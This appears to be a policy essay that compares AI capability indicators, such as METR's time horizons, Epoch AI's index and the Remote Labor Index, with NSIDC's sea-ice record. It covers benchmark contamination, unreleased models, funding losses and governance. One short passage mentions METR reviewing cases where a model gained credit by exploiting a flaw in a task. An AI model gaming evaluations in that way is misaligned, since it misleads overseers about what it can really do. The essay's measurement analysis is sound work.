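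A constant error of that size would not affect the trend. But contamination is likely to increase over time, because the longer a test has been public, the more copies and discussions of it newer models can train on. That increase would make progress look faster than it is.

A company can also train on tasks that resemble the test, which is legal and harder to detect. METR points out that companies can train on any task that is scored automatically. To avoid overestimating how well models do real work, METR would need to write more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, which it admits is hard. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far those models are behind the leading closed ones.

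Comparing test results with everyday work should show how large the problem is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal tasks. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon at an 80 percent success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the models' ECI scores were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

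Training for the test is only one possible cause of this gap. Naam's estimates depend on converting ECI points into hours, and that conversion may no longer hold for recent models. Real jobs are also messier than benchmark tasks, and METR has found that models do worse on messy tasks. It has also found that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam estimates that the gap has roughly tripled since June, which could mean that benchmark scores are becoming a worse measure of real ability, but staff may also have started giving the models harder jobs as the models improved. The comparison is good evidence that METR's hours don't apply to ordinary office work, and weaker evidence that anyone has trained for METR's tasks.

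### METR's public and private tasks

METR can check for contamination more directly. It has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of its 228 tasks, asking that nobody train on them, and kept the rest private. If a model had memorised the published solutions, removing those tasks should lower its measured time horizon.

The only large drop was for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40 percent, to about 7 hours. METR then looked at the six public tasks that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed at least once. Four of them come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.

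| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: solving programming-contest problems | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| Local research question | 0% | 0% |

METR did not conclude that the model had cheated, although a jump like this on published tasks looks suspicious. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other tasks that, like the RE-Bench problems, involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

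That explanation is plausible. RE-Bench tasks are long, so removing several that a model has passed will lower its horizon whether or not it had seen the answers. But we can't tell from METR's data whether the explanation is right, because all five RE-Bench tasks are public and there are no results for Opus 4.6 on the same kind of problem without a solution online. METR could fix this in future suites by writing similar tasks in pairs and publishing one of each pair, chosen at random.

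Even a well-designed comparison of scores on public and private tasks would detect only memorised answers. If a company had trained its model on thousands of similar optimisation problems, both scores would rise together.

### Models that outsiders can't test

The satellites cover almost the whole Arctic every day, but AI companies have unreleased models, which may be their strongest.

METR's chart covers only public models, and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. In mid-2026, METR's list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Measurement error aside, the highest published figure is therefore best read as a minimum for what AI can do.

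If companies always released models after the same delay, the public indicator would show too low a level but the right trend. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month delay means that the best internal model has about twice the horizon of the best public one. A changing delay is more serious because it distorts the trend. Suppose the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from two months to six over one year. The public record then shows only eight months of progress in twelve, and the doubling time appears to be 5.4 months instead of 3.6. An outsider would conclude that AI progress had slowed, when companies were actually waiting longer to release their models.

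Giving outside evaluators access to internal models would close much of this gap. METR had such access for its assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, but with heavy redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to withhold details that could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A public indicator would require a company to reveal much less. An evaluator could publish one score and the date of the test, after a fixed delay if necessary, and readers could at least see how far the public record lagged behind the internal models.

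### Private tests, new tests and real jobs

Keeping tasks private is the easiest protection against memorised answers, and METR does it for about 85 percent of its suite. But METR has to send each task to the computers that run the model, so for open-weight models it uses only hosts that promise to keep no data. Private tasks still saturate, and readers can't inspect them for faults.

OpenAI has published a different kind of private measurement, of how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of text from its own code that it kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, which falls as a model gives higher probability to the text that comes next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI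 used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model gave to each piece of text rose about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

This series resembles the sea-ice record more than most AI measures do. All the models face the same data, there is no pass mark, and OpenAI's chart includes an internal model. But only OpenAI can run the test, and outsiders can't check whether newer models had trained on related code. A model that predicts code better also doesn't necessarily do more useful work, so the seven-fold change doesn't show that AI is improving seven times as fast.

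Regularly replacing tasks deals with both contamination and saturation. If a publisher replaced a third of its tasks every year, each task would last three years, and consecutive suites would share two thirds of their tasks, which would help to link them. The main obstacle is the amount of work required. A 3.6-month doubling time means horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours would soon need some that take 300. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. A 300-hour task would therefore take 1,200 hours of skilled work, so METR would probably have to rely more on estimates, as it already does for most of its longest tasks.

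Another option is to test models on work that somebody has paid for. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects. Its unit is a natural one, the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. Using real projects avoids the question of whether success on artificial tasks carries over to real ones. Because people judge the results, companies can't turn the projects into automatic training exercises as easily.

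It is still a sample of freelance projects, so it doesn't cover long-term work inside an organisation. A project's price also doesn't necessarily show how hard the project is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate.

The Remote Labor Index will also run out. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects when the index appeared, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If capability keeps rising at the same pace and scores follow the S-shaped curve that the ECI assumes, scores will reach about 95 percent by the end of 2027. The publishers would then need harder projects little more than two years after releasing the index.

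## Who keeps the record and how it is published

Replacing worn-out tests and explaining the results cost money every year. Within six months in 2025, NSIDC lost support for the satellite data, the upkeep of the Sea Ice Index and the commentary. The daily extent figure continued, but for most of a year it came without much of the usual explanation.

### What NSIDC publishes, and whom it helps

NSIDC updates its charts daily with a one-day lag, according to its page *Sea Ice Today*. Anyone can download the figures for free, so outsiders can check its rankings, as Thoman did with the 2026 minimum.

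Daily figures are also the easiest to misread. *Late November 2026 Arctic Climate Update* (Thoman, 2026) reports that on November 25 the Arctic extent was the lowest for the date in three of the four major analyses. Yet the October average had been only the twelfth lowest, according to NSIDC's *Arctic and Antarctic*. Even in a stable climate, the latest year in a 48-year record would have a 1 in 48 chance of being the lowest on any given date, which works out to an average of between seven and eight "record lows for the date" a year. Because the ice changes slowly, these would tend to fall on consecutive days and could easily be mistaken for the start of a trend.

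The written analyses are the best protection against this kind of mistake. In summer 2026, Arctic extent stayed close to that of 2012, the year of the record minimum, until August. NSIDC's *Arctic zigs; Antarctic zags*, published on September 3, notes that the high-latitude Arctic Ocean was relatively cool that summer. The August average was 840,000 square kilometres above that of 2012. But NSIDC had only recently resumed its analyses after a long suspension, so anyone who saw extent tracking 2012 in July had no monthly NSIDC post to consult. The Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic & Antarctic sea ice* (2026) partly filled the gap, reporting in early August that there was no sign yet of an extreme September compared with other years since 2007.

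Analyses can also include a caveat next to the number it applies to, though someone who downloads only the spreadsheet won't see it. When NSIDC announced the 2025 minimum, it gave the long-term decline as 12.1 percent per decade and noted that the past two decades showed no significant trend. Climate.us drew both trends on one graph of the 2026 minimum and explained that the flat line since 2007 doesn't mean the ice is recovering.

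NSIDC marks its announcements as preliminary because later weather can prove them wrong. In September 2026 it wrote that the ice had "likely" reached its minimum, and a year earlier it noted that late melting or wind had reduced the extent further in 2005 and 2010. Such wording helps the public only if journalists keep the word "likely". A rule in NSIDC's *Charctic Interactive Sea Ice Graph* is more dependable. The graph doesn't show a year as the record low until the year is over, which protects even people who never read a caveat.

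Version numbers and technical reports mainly help specialists. NSIDC published a list of changes and a separate technical analysis with Version 4 of the Sea Ice Index. It also stopped distinguishing between near-real-time and final data, so the kind of routine replacement that reordered 2023 and 2024 should no longer happen. Few newspaper readers will open the technical analysis, but it protects them indirectly by giving scientists a chance to catch errors like the undocumented change in the Antarctic record.

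NSIDC's Sea Ice Analysis Tool, which was discontinued in October 2025, let users plot anomalies against a reference period they chose. Careful readers could check whether a claim depended on the baseline, but the tool also let people pick the baseline that best suited their argument. Charctic, which is still running, lets readers choose which years to display and switch between the average and the median, but it always uses 1981 to 2010 as the baseline. A fixed baseline is probably better for most people.

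### Three losses in six months

NOAA made the first cut on May 5, 2025, when it ended its support for the Sea Ice Index and several other snow and ice products. NSIDC moved them to a "Basic" level of service, according to its *Level of Service Update for Data Products* (2025). The index would continue to update automatically, but NSIDC could no longer promise to answer questions or fix faults quickly. NSIDC's director, Mark Serreze, said the data would not disappear, according to E&E News' *Threats to NOAA-funded snow and ice data products alarm polar scientists*. In November 2026, NSIDC's page for the index still carried the Basic service notice.

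Seven weeks later, on June 24, NSIDC learned that the Department of Defense would stop processing and delivering the satellite data by June 30, according to NSIDC's *SSMIS Data Discontinuation Affecting Sea Ice Index and Sea Ice CDR* (2025). NOAA's *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025), issued the next day, listed the change as a termination. The military then postponed the cutoff twice, first to July 31 and then to September 2026, when it expected to retire the satellites.

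Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025) quotes a Navy spokesperson who said the original plan was part of a modernisation effort, and that officials found a way to keep the data flowing after hearing from other government users. But NOAA's *Defense Meteorological Satellite Program* told users to expect only "best effort" support, eight hours a day, five days a week. NSIDC warned that gaps might continue because the department had given the data a lower priority since late spring.

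The military built these satellites for its own needs, and the climate record was a by-product, so the record could have broken without anyone intending to harm it. Six days would have been far too short to calibrate a replacement, but Japan's AMSR2 was already in orbit. *SSMIS data processing extended through 31 July 2025* (2025) mentions that NSIDC had a prototype product that used AMSR2, with a one-week lag.

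The most recent cut was to the commentary. NASA pays for much of NSIDC's work through a large renewable contract, but the sea-ice site, which has millions of visitors a year, relied on separate agreements (Harvey, 2025, *Shutdown, Trump budget threaten popular sea ice website*). NSIDC usually obtained these by sending NASA unsolicited proposals. The latest agreement ran out in 2025, and NASA had not approved another. On October 15, NSIDC stopped its monthly posts and withdrew several tools, but it kept the daily images, Charctic, the spreadsheets, and the announcements of each year's maximum and minimum.

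The monthly analyses resumed in September 2026, but NSIDC's *Ice Sheets Today*, a similar service covering melting on Greenland and Antarctica, remains suspended for lack of funding.

The daily figure was the part least likely to be lost because computers produce it. Serreze told Harvey that most of the satellite information arrives more or less automatically. The analyses take scientists' time every month, so they are an obvious place to save money, although they do the most to prevent misreading. A publisher who wants to keep both the figure and the analyses should pay for them from the same budget.

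### Copies and parallel records

NSIDC's NOAA programme is the only archive for many of its products, and NSIDC warns that their long-term security depends on federal funding. Outsiders have made copies of the main sea-ice figures. Someone downloaded NSIDC's *Sea ice analysis data spreadsheets* (2025) on October 26, 2025, and deposited them with a social-science data archive in Michigan two days later. The Data Rescue Project, which preserves government data, also lists the spreadsheets in its catalogue. The file of daily Arctic extents is only 1.7 megabytes, so it is easy to copy. But the Michigan copy preserves the record only up to October 25, 2025, and the archive hasn't checked its contents.

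If NSIDC stopped publishing, only another working record could give the public a daily figure. JAXA publishes its own extent figures and the Met Office uses the European OSISAF index, so the public would still have a daily figure, but would lose some detail. In the Juneau Empire's *Trump administration stopping NOAA data service used to monitor sea ice*, Thoman says that the Japanese and European programmes don't provide the same regional information, which matters for projects such as building a port at Nome in Alaska.

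Parallel records reduce the risk that funding withdrawals will leave no record at all. Suppose a series needs three funders, one each for the satellite, the data processing and the commentary, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If there are instead three separate records, each with one funder and the same 10 percent risk, the chance of losing all three in a year is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

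The real risks are less independent than that. All three American losses involved agencies of one government. NSIDC and JAXA both now use AMSR2, so a failure of that sensor would affect both records. Funding from several countries reduces the political risk, but it doesn't reduce the technical risk unless the records also use different instruments.

### Who pays for AI indicators, and who could stop them

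METR relies on donations and says it takes no money from AI companies, although they have given it free use of their models. Its stated policy is to publish a result once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can defend, so a company can't easily suppress a bad result for a model it has already released. Companies have much more power over results for unreleased models, because they decide whether METR may test them and, as in the Anthropic assessment, what the public may read.

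METR compares well with NSIDC on openness. It publishes its analysis code and raw data, keeps the original Time Horizon 1.0 figures next to the current ones, and dates its changes in a public log. Several criticisms discussed in earlier sections, including ErnestScribbler's, were possible only because outsiders could rerun METR's analysis.

Its version numbers are less informative. METR corrected its curve-fitting in March 2026 but still called the series Time Horizon 1.1. An article written in February and another written in April could therefore both quote "Time Horizon 1.1" for the same model, with figures that differ by up to 20 percent. Calling the corrected series 1.2 would have removed the ambiguity. The correction has a one-line entry in the log, which omits the size of the change.

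METR also has no fixed schedule. From March 2025 to May 2026, the gaps between additions to its log ranged from one day to just over ten weeks. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity.

A loss of funding would also hurt METR's indicator more than it hurt NSIDC's. METR has to set up each new model, look for cases where it gained credit by exploiting a flaw in a task, and have several people review the suspicious ones, so without staff there would be no new figures. Outsiders could save a copy of the published data, but they couldn't continue the series, because METR keeps most of its tasks private. METR could guard against this by arranging for another organisation to take over the tasks if it closes.

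Epoch AI's index is cheaper to run because it reuses existing scores. But somebody has to run the benchmarks, so the ECI depends on companies and researchers for data, much as the sea-ice record depended on the military. If they stopped testing new models on shared benchmarks, Epoch AI would have to do more of the testing itself.

Google DeepMind funded the paper by Ho and colleagues, and its researchers worked on it. Google's models appear in the index, so this is a conflict of interest, although it is not evidence of bias. The most obvious way to favour a company would be to choose benchmarks that suit it. Suppose nine benchmarks each put a model at 150 and a vision test puts it at 156. With equal weights, the model's overall score is 150.6. Adding two more vision tests with the same score raises it to 151.5. At 15 points a year, that gain equals about three weeks of progress. It could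 decide a close ranking, but it is well within the five-point margin for a tie, so the tie rule also limits how much a sponsor could gain from a modest bias.

Artificial Analysis, a private company, runs its own tests, often soon after a model comes out, and numbers the versions of its main index. It sells more detailed data and services to businesses, which gives it a reason to keep publishing that doesn't depend on donors or governments. It also has an incentive to stay on good terms with the industry it measures, and to issue frequent rankings even when the leading models are too close to tell apart.

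AI developers have the best access, since they can measure models before release. Anthropic keeps a version of the ECI, and OpenAI tracks how well its models predict a private collection of its code. Such a series can be more consistent than any public one because the company controls the test and the models. But the company also decides which figures to release, and it can abandon the series whenever its needs change, much as the Navy planned to stop supplying data when it modernised.

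The publisher of a public indicator that uses a company's data should therefore get a written agreement that the company will give notice before ending access. Six days would not be enough for METR to evaluate even one model. Several months would give a publisher time to test old models on new tasks and work out a conversion.

### Official indicators

Two official efforts deal with some of these problems. In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on a five-level scale in nine areas, such as language, vision and social interaction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, based on about two years of its own evaluations.

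The OECD's scales are easier to explain to a minister than ECI points, and nine separate ratings avoid the assumption that capability is one thing. But the scales are too coarse to show a change of pace promptly. If AI normally took two years to rise one level and then began to progress twice as fast, the indicator could take up to a year to show any change. The UK institute can follow trends much more closely, and has tested some models before their release. But companies cooperate voluntarily, so it can lose access, as METR can.

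| Indicator | Publisher | Schedule | Versions | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR, a nonprofit | Irregular | Numbered, with the first still online | Companies control access to unreleased models |
| ECI | Epoch AI, a research group | As new scores arrive | One scale, refitted over time | Google DeepMind funded the method paper |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Private company | Often soon after a release | Numbered | It sells services to businesses |
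| Internal indices | AI developers | When the company chooses | Up to the company | The company measures itself |
| OECD indicators | Intergovernmental body | First version in June 2025 | Labelled as a trial | Governments direct the work |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | UK government institute | First report in December 2025 | Separate reports | Companies grant access voluntarily |

None of these combines a fixed publication schedule, documented versions and regular explanations from people who know the data, as NSIDC does at its best. METR comes closest on documentation and Artificial Analysis on speed.

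### One public body or several private ones

The usual argument for having a public body keep the record is that nobody else would pay for one that takes decades to become useful. This is convincing for sea ice, which needs satellites. It is weaker for AI, where two small research groups and a company already produce indicators. Funding will matter more if testing AI on longer tasks becomes too expensive for donors.

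Access is a better reason for government involvement. Only a government can require every leading company to submit its unreleased models to the same test on the same dates. Private groups have to negotiate for access, and a company that expects a poor or alarming result can decline. A compulsory test would also make it harder for companies to hide accelerating progress by delaying a release.

The main argument on the other side is that NSIDC, which belongs to a university and kept control of its methods, still lost much of its service in 2025 when federal support ended. A government that hopes to attract AI investment, or is worried about its own spending, might be just as willing to let an AI indicator lapse. Private groups with different funders are less likely to fail at the same time.

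When there are several indicators, people can quote whichever one supports their point. With sea ice this does little harm, because the records give different rankings but all show that the ice is shrinking. AI indicators can differ on more important questions, such as whether progress has sped up at all. A law or company policy that relies on an indicator should therefore name one series and one version in advance, and use the others as checks.

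A public body and private groups could also divide the work. The public body, preferably funded by more than one country, could secure access to models, store every published version, and keep private tasks safe if their owner closes. METR, Epoch AI and others could keep designing the tests and arguing about the results. Governments would provide the legal power that private groups lack. If one government withdrew its money, the measurements could continue, at least for models already on sale.
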